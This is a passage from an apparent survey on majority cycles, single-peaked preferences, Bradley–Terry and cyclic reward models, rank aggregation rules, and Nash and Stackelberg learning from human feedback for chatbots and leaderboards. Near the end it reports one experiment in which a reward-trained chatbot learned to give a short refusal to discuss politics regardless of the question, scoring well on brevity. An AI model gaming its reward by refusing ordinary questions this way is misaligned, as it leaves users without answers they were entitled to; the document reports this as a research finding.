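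Elections also show, on a larger scale, that rankings can depart from a single axis without producing a cycle. According to *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?* (2015), the rankings in real elections are almost never single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues note that PrefLib, a widely used library of preference data, contains no single-peaked set of complete rankings without ties. Yet Barbaro and Kurella found cycles in only 0.06% of triples in their election surveys.

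One reason they are rare is that other patterns of preference also prevent them. Sen (1966), in *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions*, proved that majorities are consistent under a more general condition called value restriction. For every three options, there must be one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Elsholtz and List (2005), in *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions*, match these cases to simpler patterns:

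| For each three options | Pattern | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| One is never last | Single-peaked | Short, medium and long answers |
| One is never first | Single-caved: people like options more the further they are from a least favourite point | A clear yes, a clear no and a vague answer between them |
| One is never second | Two groups: everyone puts one group wholly above the other | A refusal and two real answers |

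In the last example, some people think the chatbot should refuse and rank the refusal first, while everyone else ranks it last. People can also disagree about which of the two real answers is better. Each of the three answers may then be somebody's last choice, in which case no single line fits everyone's rankings. Even so, there cannot be a majority cycle if the number of people is odd.

Value restriction prevents cycles because a cycle needs all three of Condorcet's rankings, and the condition always excludes at least one of them in each direction. Elkind and colleagues show that no more permissive rule about which rankings people may hold can guarantee this, because any rule that allows all three of Condorcet's rankings lets some odd-sized group form a cycle. The profile of seven people fails value restriction and avoids a cycle only because five people outvote the other two.

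### Why partial agreement is usually enough

Exact numbers matter because opposite rankings cancel. One person with A>B>C and another with C>B>A add one vote to each side of every pair. Once all such opposites cancel, at most three kinds of ranking remain. According to Elsholtz and List, the majorities form a cycle exactly when the remaining rankings are Condorcet's three, in either direction, and fewer than half of the remaining people hold each one. In the profile of seven, nothing cancels and five people hold A>B>C, so there is no cycle.

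This helps explain the results of a simulation that Feld and Grofman describe, published by Niemi in 1969. Niemi generated random rankings of three options and varied the share that were single-peaked on a common line. A Condorcet winner existed more often when that share was larger. For any fixed share, consistent majorities also became more likely as the number of voters grew.

Suppose each of 101 evaluators has an 80% chance of holding one of the four rankings that fit the line from short to long, with all four equally likely. Otherwise, the evaluator holds one of the two rankings that put the medium answer last. On average, the medium answer then gets 60% of the votes against each of the others. The chance of a cycle is below 1%, compared with about 9% if all six rankings are equally likely.

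Feld and Grofman argue that whether a cycle occurs depends on the balance of rankings left after opposing ones cancel, rather than on the share of single-peaked rankings itself. Niemi's exceptions were random, so in a large group they mostly offset one another. In the group of 101 people, nobody offset the single exception, and it completed a cycle. Partial single-peakedness therefore makes cycles unlikely when people depart from the line in different ways, but it does not rule them out when people depart in the same way.

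### One line doesn't rescue Bradley–Terry

Preferences that fit a line perfectly can still violate the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose evaluators rank a short (S), a medium (M) and a long (L) answer, and 35% rank them S>M>L, 10% M>S>L, 20% M>L>S and 35% L>M>S. All four rankings fit the line from short to long.

| Comparison | Winner | Share of votes | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium against long | Medium | 65% | 0.62 |
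| Long against short | Long | 55% | 0.20 |
| Medium against short | Medium | 65% | 0.62 |

The majority order is medium first, then long, then short. The log-odds around the loop from medium to long to short and back to medium sum to 0.62 + 0.20 − 0.62 = 0.20, but the Bradley–Terry model requires every such sum to be zero. From the first two log-odds, the model predicts that medium beats short 69% of the time.

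The model fails because it treats the line as a quality score. Medium loses to short only among people whose favourite is short, and to long only among people whose favourite is long. Each group is 35% of people, so medium beats short and long equally often. But if long had a higher quality score than short, the model would predict a bigger lead for medium over short than over long. This misfit is small, and detecting it would take about 1,200 independent votes per pair.

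Some other shares on the same line make Bradley–Terry rank the answers in the wrong order. Suppose 40% rank S>M>L, 5% rank M>S>L, 35% rank M>L>S and 20% rank L>M>S. Medium beats short with 60% and long with 80%, and long beats short with 55%. If all pairs meet equally often, short has more total wins than long, so the model ranks short above long. It predicts that 54% prefer short to long, but 55% prefer long to short. These rates also violate strong stochastic transitivity, so changing the link function wouldn't help. A reward model trained on such votes would favour short answers over long ones, against the majority's preference, even though there is no cycle and everyone's preferences fit one line.

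### Cycles in several dimensions

Cycles become possible again with two dimensions. Suppose people care about both length and formality, and each prefers answers closer to a favourite point on a plane. Suppose also that three answers, A, B and C, sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Three people can then hold Condorcet's three rankings. A person on the side between A and B, nearer to A, ranks A>B>C. A person on the side between B and C, nearer to B, ranks B>C>A, and a person on the side between C and A, nearer to C, ranks C>A>B.

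*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) showed that majority cycles can extend far beyond three options. When every point in the space is an option, there is usually no Condorcet winner, and a series of majority votes can lead from almost any point to almost any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended this result to a wider class of preferences. Whoever chooses the options and the order of the votes could in theory steer the group to an outcome that nearly everyone dislikes.

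Later work makes McKelvey's result less alarming. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, found that votes are much easier to steer towards the centre of the space than away from it, so realistic series of votes will probably end near the centre. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, gave conditions under which no alternative can defeat the average voter's favourite if a 64% majority is needed. McKelvey's result also depends on a continuous range of options. A prompt with four answers offers only four points, and the majorities among them may well fit a ranking.

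A cycle also doesn't show how many dimensions people's preferences have. Elkind and colleagues discuss a standard extension of single-peakedness to several axes, in which a person must prefer B to A if B lies between their favourite and A on every axis. Any set of rankings of up to four answers fits two such axes, and any set of rankings of up to 16 answers fits three. Finding that two axes fit everyone's rankings of four answers is therefore not evidence that people care about two things. Similarly, a statistical model with two numbers per chatbot can represent a cycle, but those numbers need not correspond to anything that evaluators judge.

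### Testing for a line directly

Full rankings allow a more direct test for a single axis than looking for cycles. With three answers, one only needs to count how many people rank each answer last. The answer with the fewest last places goes in the middle of the axis, and the people who ranked it last don't fit. This is the smallest number of people one must remove to make the rest single-peaked. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) defines this measure for any number of options.

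| Rankings | Majority cycle? | People to remove | Size of the cycle sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 S>M>L, 10 M>S>L, 20 M>L>S, 35 L>M>S | No | 0 of 100 | 0.20 |
| 5 A>B>C, 1 B>C>A, 1 C>A>B | No | 1 of 7 | 2.67 |
| 50 A>B>C, 50 B>C>A, 1 C>A>B | Yes | 1 of 101 | 4.64 |
| Condorcet's three rankings | Yes | 1 of 3 | 2.08 |

With three answers, some line always fits at least two thirds of the evaluators, because at least one answer is ranked last by no more than a third of them and can be placed in the middle. Finding a line that fits 70% of evaluators therefore means very little. A researcher would need to compare that figure with the result for random rankings, using the same number of evaluators and the same search for the best line.

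With more than three answers, checking each set of three separately isn't enough. One person who ranks A>B>C>D and another who ranks D>B>C>A pass the test on every set of three, but Elkind and colleagues show that no single line fits both. A and D must be at the ends because each is ranked last by one person. The first person's ranking then requires the order A, B, C, D, but on that line the second person, whose favourite is D, should prefer C to B.

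A fast algorithm can find a line that fits everyone, if there is one. Finding the fewest people to remove so that a line fits the rest is much harder in general, though one fast method never removes more than twice as many as necessary. With four answers there are only 12 different lines, so a computer can try them all. This would be possible with CoVal, OpenAI's dataset of ranked answers. If its roughly 17 evaluators per prompt ranked four answers at random, any given line would fit about six of them on average, and the best of the 12 would fit more.

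Choosing the line beforehand is more informative than searching for one that fits, because a line found by searching may not correspond to length, tone or any other recognizable property. For example, a researcher could order the answers by word count and see how many people's rankings fit that order. A researcher could also remove answers instead of people, which could show, for instance, that the rankings fit a line once a refusal is left out.

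A large survey in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* came close to collecting the right data. About 15,000 people in five countries picked their favourite of four answers: two written for opposite ends of a scale of values, such as traditional and secular, a balanced answer, and a chatbot's default reply. The researchers scored choices of the two opposing answers as 0 and 1 and the balanced answer as 0.5, then averaged each person's scores across prompts. In every country, the averages clustered around 0.5 but varied widely.

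These results suggest that people differ in where on the scale they want answers to fall, but they don't show that preferences are single-peaked. Someone who chose the traditional answer may have ranked the balanced one last. A person who picks the two extremes equally often also gets the same average, 0.5, as someone who always picks the balanced answer. One extra question, asking which of the three written answers was worst, would have shown whether people ranked the balanced one last.

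### What a line does for honest reporting

When preferences fall along a shared line, a developer can also choose an answer without rewarding people who misstate their preferences. Suppose five people want answers of 50, 100, 200, 300 and 500 words, and the developer picks the median, 200. The person who wants 100 words gains nothing by asking for 50, since the median stays at 200. Asking for 400 would move it to 300, which is worse for them. If the developer used the average instead, the result would be 230 words, and the person who wants 500 could get that by asking for 1,850.

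Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem says that if people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rules that always name a single winner without using chance are those that let one person decide. Many other rules are strategyproof when everyone's preferences fit a fixed line. Moulin proved in 1980 that if such a rule also treats everyone equally and never picks an option when everyone prefers another, it must take the median of people's favourites and a set of fixed extra points, which work like additional voters.

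If people's true rankings form a cycle, at least one person's preferences don't fit the line, so this guarantee no longer covers everyone. Someone can also create a cycle on purpose by reporting a false ranking. Suppose three people rank A>B>C, B>A>C and C>A>B. These rankings fit a line with A in the middle, and A is the Condorcet winner. If the second person instead reports B>C>A, the majorities form a cycle. If the developer uses B whenever there is no Condorcet winner, the second person gets their favourite. The false report would fail if the developer accepted only rankings that fit the line, or asked only for favourites and took the median.

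Elkind and colleagues prove that choosing the Condorcet winner is strategyproof as long as one exists both before and after someone misreports their preferences. Cycles below first place therefore don't make this rule manipulable. A cycle at the top leaves no Condorcet winner, so the rule needs some other way to choose, which people may be able to exploit.

Some strategyproof methods don't need preferences to fall along a single axis. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez et al., 2026) studies people who value answers by adding up several weighted features. One method picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. Another holds a separate vote on each pair of answers and counts only which answer each person prefers, so nobody gains by exaggerating how much they care.

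Separate votes remain strategyproof when the majorities form a cycle, but they achieve little. Suppose the three choices come up equally often and the chatbot follows the majority on each, giving A instead of B, B instead of C and C instead of A. Each person's gains and losses from these decisions add up to zero, whatever value they place on the answers, so on average everyone is as well off as if the chatbot had tossed a coin.

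## Ranking and training when preferences may be cyclic

A leaderboard has to rank its entries, and a chatbot has to give some answer, even when majority preferences form a cycle. There are workable ways to do both. But most of the gains that researchers report for cycle-aware methods come from constructed data, or from tests in which cycles could not have caused the gains.

The example throughout this section is a population from earlier in which 45% of evaluators rank A over B over C, 30% rank B over C over A, and 25% rank C over A over B. So 70% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer C to A.

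### Models with room for a cycle

Bertrand and colleagues' model gives each item two numbers, u and v, which can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to the point (u, v). The log-odds that i beats j, uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ, are the determinant of the two arrows. Their absolute value is the area of the parallelogram the arrows span, and they are positive if the shorter turn from i to j is anticlockwise. An item therefore beats every item less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to every item less than half a turn clockwise from it.

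A recipe from Liu and colleagues, the team behind *Close and Sort*, gives these arrows for the example:

| Item | u | v | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 90° |
| B | −0.85 | 0 | 180° |
| C | 0.20 | −1.30 | 279° |

The log-odds of A over B are 0 × 0 − 1 × (−0.85) = 0.85, which gives A a 70% chance of beating B. The turns from A to B, B to C and C back to A are 90°, 99° and 171°. Each is less than 180°, so each item beats the next and the majorities form a cycle.

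In the Bradley–Terry special case, v is always 1, so all the arrows point upwards. This puts them within the same half-turn, so they can't form a cycle.

Two numbers per item can reproduce any win rates among three items, but not all win rates among four. No fourth item can beat all three members of a cycle, because those three would have to lie within the half-turn ahead of it, and items within a half-turn cannot form a cycle. This limitation is serious because in every collection of human votes where Gharat and colleagues found a cycle, some other item beat every member of the cycle.

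The General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues gives each answer several pairs of numbers. To compare two answers, it computes a determinant from each of their corresponding pairs and adds up the results, with weights that depend on the prompt. With enough pairs, the model can reproduce any table of win rates. It processes each answer only once, so comparing every pair among 20 answers takes 20 passes, while a model that processes two answers together would need 190.

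However, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for any fixed number of pairs, some cycle leaves no room for an item that beats all its members. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model solves this by adding an ordinary score r:

log-odds of i over j = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + cyclic term

An item with a high enough score ranks above any cycle. The score and the cyclic term separate cleanly only if the vectors in the cyclic term average to zero. In one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic term probably captured some of the ranking too.

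The Bayesian intransitive Bradley–Terry model of Okahara and colleagues also adds a cyclic part to a score difference, but it pulls that part towards zero unless the votes support it. It then estimates the probability that the majorities fit a ranking. In simulations with ten items, 20 votes per pair and large cyclic parts, its 95% intervals contained the true log-odds 93% of the time, compared with 36% for a plain Bradley–Terry model.

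Okahara and colleagues have applied this approach to animals, not chatbots. When they fitted an extended version of the model to 10,693 fights among ten canaries, every draw from its estimated distribution contained a cycle. Pooling nine months of fights may have contributed to the cycle, because females tended to dominate their mates in the breeding season. For 503 encounters among nine guanacos, the probability that the majorities fit a ranking was 63%. For a leaderboard the size of Arena's, the model would need 90,525 cyclic terms in addition to 426 free scores, and the computation required to fit it rises steeply with the number of items.

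### Accuracy on constructed cycles and on ordinary data

On the four cyclic datasets that Zhang and colleagues built from UltraFeedback, their model was right 100% of the time, compared with 50% to 63% for Bradley–Terry. The test used prompts from the training data but different pairs of answers.

Huang and colleagues built a harder test by adding a fourth answer that beats all three members of a cycle. Accuracy first rose to about 75%, the score of a model that picks the fourth answer over the others but does no better than chance within the cycle. It then approached 100% as the models learned the cycle. The hybrid model reached the 75% stage faster than a General Preference Model with two pairs of numbers, and a version with one pair never learned the cycle.

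These results show that the models can represent cycles. The practical value of this ability depends on the models' accuracy on ordinary data. Both teams trained reward models on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on separate benchmarks of labelled answers. The ranges cover different numbers of dimensions.

| Benchmark and size of the underlying language model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid model |
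|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 2 billion parameters | 74.9% | 80.3–82.3% | – |
| RewardBench, 8 billion | 90.6% | 91.4–91.9% | – |
| RewardBench 2, 2 billion | 55.9% | 55.3–56.4% | 57.1–57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, 8 billion | 70.1% | 69.7–70.1% | 70.7–71.0% |

The large gain in the first row, up to 7.4 points, probably doesn't come from representing cycles. Each RewardBench item compares two answers to a prompt, and a single pair can't contain a cycle. Most RewardBench 2 items involve picking the best of four answers, and a score can always rank the right one first. The extra numbers may make training easier or let the model adapt better to each prompt.

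The gains on RewardBench 2 are also about as large as the effects of minor design choices. With the larger language model, removing one constraint from a version of the hybrid model raised its accuracy from 70.7% to 71.3%, above the best result for the full model. A more direct test would be to predict held-out human votes on all three pairs in each of many triples.

Zhang and colleagues also used their model to train chatbots, then had GPT-4 Turbo compare the chatbots' answers with its own. In all 12 comparisons with Bradley–Terry, their model led to a higher win rate, but also to longer answers. After a correction for length, its win rate was lower in ten of the 12.

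Huang and colleagues report that training with the hybrid model scored 46.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with answers judged by a language model, compared with 40.9% for Bradley–Terry. But their schedule doubled the weight of the score part in the first round and gave the cyclic part no weight. By the third round, the cyclic part had only 42% of its normal weight, so the improvement is weak evidence that the cyclic part helped.

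### Turning a circle into a list

Election theorists have devised many rules for ranking options when majorities may form a cycle. Lanctot and colleagues compare several of these rules on criteria that include whether adding near-copies of an option can change the result.

| Rule | How it ranks | Result in the example | Can copies change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | By the number of opponents beaten | Three-way tie | Yes |
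| Ranked pairs | Accepts majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle | A, B, C | No |
| Schulze | Rates each chain of majorities by its weakest link, and puts X above Y if the best chain from X to Y is stronger than the best one back | A, B, C | No |
| Kemeny | Picks the order that agrees with the most votes | A, B, C | Yes |
| Borda | By total votes won | A, B, C | Yes |

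All of these except Borda put a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. With three items in a cycle, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny all override the weakest majority, here C's 55% majority over A.

Borda matters because it gives the same order as Bradley–Terry when evaluators compare every pair equally often. It agrees with the other rules here, but not if the three groups make up 47%, 42% and 11% of evaluators. Then 58% of evaluators prefer A to B, 89% prefer B to C, and 53% prefer C to A. B has the most total wins, so Borda and Bradley–Terry put it first, while ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny still put A first.

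Copies are a practical concern on leaderboards, where developers may enter several versions of one chatbot. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Bradley–Terry scores predict that A beats C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, Elo's prediction falls to 63%, even though A's actual win rate against C is still 90%.

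The main difficulty with Kemeny's rule is the amount of computation, since 20 items have 2.4 quintillion possible orders. Liu and colleagues' CloseSort algorithm finds the best order quickly when the two-number model holds. It weights each pair by its log-odds, so the best order is the one that would be most probable if each pair's result were independent. It has three steps:

1. Add up all the arrows and draw one more, the closing arrow, that cancels the total.
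2. Sort all the arrows anticlockwise by direction.
3. Start just after the closing arrow and read off the items.

In the example, the arrows add up to (−0.65, −0.30), so the closing arrow is (0.65, 0.30), which points at 25°. The next arrows are A at 90°, B at 180° and C at 279°, so the order is A, B, C.

The method works because the arrows form a closed polygon when laid end to end. For any order of the items, the log-odds of each earlier item over each later one add up to twice the polygon's signed area, which is largest when the arrows are sorted by direction. For Bradley–Terry scores, sorting by direction is the same as sorting by score.

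Liu and colleagues tested CloseSort on their 3,600 sets of judge results, about a third of which contain a cycle. They first approximated each table of log-odds with two numbers per chatbot, then measured regret, which is how far an order falls short of the best possible one, as a share of all the log-odds. On the sets with a cycle, average regret was 5.5% for CloseSort, 7.1% for Copeland and 9.9% for Borda. Over all 3,600 sets, however, Copeland did slightly better than CloseSort.

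The 44% may overstate the benefit for leaderboards. Each set has seven chatbots, so a computer can find the best order by trying all 5,040 orders. Speed matters for longer lists, but CloseSort needs a result for every pair, which large leaderboards lack. Regret also measures agreement with results on the same five questions that produced the ranking, so an order that fits them better won't necessarily predict results on new questions better. After the two-number approximation, only 103 of the 1,249 sets with a cycle still had one, which suggests that most of the cycles were slight.

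### Choosing by lottery

A maximal lottery picks an item at random, with probabilities set so that no rival choice would get more votes against it on average. It doesn't require the items to be put in order. Lanctot and colleagues' ranking of 20 chatbots is based on this strategy.

We can work out these probabilities by hand for Condorcet's three rankings in equal numbers. Each item then beats the next by the same margin, m. Let the lottery pick A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Against a rival that always picks A, the lottery gains m when it picks C and loses m when it picks B, so its average result is m(c − b). This can't be negative, so c must be at least b. Against B, the same reasoning requires a to be at least c, and against C, it requires b to be at least a. All three conditions hold only if each probability is one third.

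In the 45–30–25 example, A beats B by 40 points, B beats C by 50, and C beats A by 10. As in the GPT4All cycle, each item's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the lottery picks A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%.

Copies don't distort the lottery, but its probabilities can change abruptly when two items are nearly tied. If C's majority over A shrinks to 50.1% and the other majorities stay the same, the lottery still picks C about 44% of the time. If it falls to 49.9%, A becomes the Condorcet winner and C's probability drops to zero. With realistic numbers of votes, nobody could tell these two cases apart.

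### Training on the same cycle

Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, replaces the reward model with a model that predicts how often one answer is preferred to another. Two chatbots then compete to give the preferred answer until neither can improve. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that the result is a maximal lottery if indifferent people choose at random and training doesn't penalize drifting from the starting model.

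*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) makes the two players take turns. A Leader answers first, then a Follower sees that answer and tries to beat it. The Leader learns to give the answer that does best against the Follower's reply. In the example, A gets 45% against its strongest opponent, and B and C get 30% and 25% against theirs, so the Leader picks A.

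With no drift penalty, the methods would produce these answers in the example:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reward model, all pairs compared equally | A |
| Reward model, A and B never compared | B |
| Reward model, B and C never compared | C |
| Nash learning | A 50%, B 10%, C 40% |
| Stackelberg learning | A, then C if the user asks for another answer, then B |

The reward model can give any of the three the highest score, depending on which comparisons the developer collected. The other two methods avoid this if they have accurate win rates for every pair.

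Liu and colleagues prove that Nash learning mixes several answers exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. They see this as a way to preserve minority preferences. But how often an answer appears needn't match the share of people who favour it. In the example, B is the favourite of 30% of people and appears 10% of the time, while C is the favourite of 25% and appears 40% of the time. And if 51% of people prefer one answer to each of the others, Nash learning gives only that answer.

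Stackelberg learning can do better than the Nash lottery for a user who is willing to ask again. In the example, 45% of users get their favourite answer on the first try, and all users get it within three. With independent draws from the Nash lottery, 36% get it on the first try and 67% within three. Much of this advantage comes from not repeating answers, so any chatbot that gave a different answer each time would also have that part of it.

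Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small version of Google's Gemma 2 with reward-model and Nash-type methods, using 2,048 simulated votes on the colours red, green and blue. When the preferences formed a symmetrical cycle, the Nash-type method produced each colour about a third of the time. The reward-model method settled on one colour, green in that run, although no colour was better than the others.

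Another of their examples shows that Nash learning can also help when there is no cycle. Two of five people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. A majority prefers blue to each of the other colours, but red wins more individual comparisons, 7 to blue's 6. Reward-model training chose red, and the Nash-type method chose blue.

Pásztor and colleagues trained a small chatbot, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on prompts from HelpSteer2. They treated five criteria, such as correctness and brevity, as voters, with a separate reward model for each. With 20 answers per prompt, majorities of the criteria formed a cycle on 57% of prompts. These cycles reflect disagreement among criteria rather than people, and five random rankings of 20 answers would almost always produce a cycle.

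| Chatbot after training | Preference over the original | Preference over the Nash version |
|---|---|---|
| Reward training | 59% | 39% |
| Nash learning | 72% | – |
| Stackelberg, first answer | 73% | 50% |
| Stackelberg, revised answer | 80% | 59% |

The first answer from Stackelberg learning was no better than the Nash version's. The gain came from the revised answer, which takes a second round of generation. The poor result for reward training may also have little to do with cycles. The training maximised the average reward across the five criteria, and the chatbot ended up giving one short refusal to discuss politics, which does well on brevity and simplicity whatever the question.

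In a larger test, Pásztor and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on comparisons from a language-model judge. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9% to 35% for first answers and 45% for revised ones. But on a test of following exact instructions, the revised answers scored 62%, below the chatbot's 67% before training. The test did not include reward or Nash training on the same judge's comparisons, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from handling cycles.

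### Should leaderboards keep Bradley–Terry?

One score per chatbot is easy to read, and its measured misfit on Arena votes is small, at about 0.0013 bits per vote. Tang and colleagues' results for Elo suggest that simple models also need fewer votes. On RewardBench 2, the larger Bradley–Terry reward model matched the General Preference Model.

However, a model with a small average loss can still rank the wrong chatbot first. Suppose 20 chatbots all meet equally often. A wins 52% of votes against B. The other 18 are evenly matched with each other, and against each of them A wins 79% of votes and B wins 80%. A is the Condorcet winner, but B has more total wins, so Bradley–Terry ranks B first and predicts that it wins 51% of votes against A. The average loss is about 0.00002 bits per vote, far below the loss measured on Arena, because the model makes a noticeable error on just one of the 190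 pairs.

Which chatbot should come first in this case depends on what the ranking is for. B is the better choice for someone who wants the chatbot that wins most often against the whole field. For someone choosing between A and B, the head-to-head result matters more. On present evidence, the arguments for replacing Bradley–Terry altogether and for publishing only its scores are both weak.

### What a leaderboard could publish

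A leaderboard could keep its scores and add a few figures that let readers look for cycles themselves.

| Figure | What readers could check |
|---|---|
| Win rate and number of decisive votes for every pair | Whether a lead or a cycle is larger than chance would explain |
| Cyclic share, beside the share in simulated Bradley–Terry votes | How much of the misfit is noise |
| Smith set, with how often each chatbot stays in it when votes are resampled | Whether a cycle could affect first place |

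Resampling matters for the Smith set because a single near-tie can change its members. Pairs that have never been compared should be marked as missing, because filling them in with the model's predictions would hide any cycle that passes through them.

Okahara and colleagues suggest another format, which sorts items into blocks and ranks one block above another only if the evidence supports every comparison between their members. With a strict limit on errors, all ten canaries stayed in one block. A companion diagram with an arrow for each well-supported majority still showed which birds dominated which, including a cycle of three. On a leaderboard, the two displays could show that the order of the leading chatbots is unsettled and which comparisons are clear.

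Arena could do this for only the top ten of its 427 chatbots. Those ten form 45 pairs, and detecting a 52% majority on one pair with 80% probability takes about 4,900 independent votes. All 45 pairs would take about 220,000 votes, or 2.4% of the number Arena has already collected. Arena would have to spread the votes evenly over the pairs and use the same mix of prompts and languages for each, so that differences in the mix don't create a cycle.
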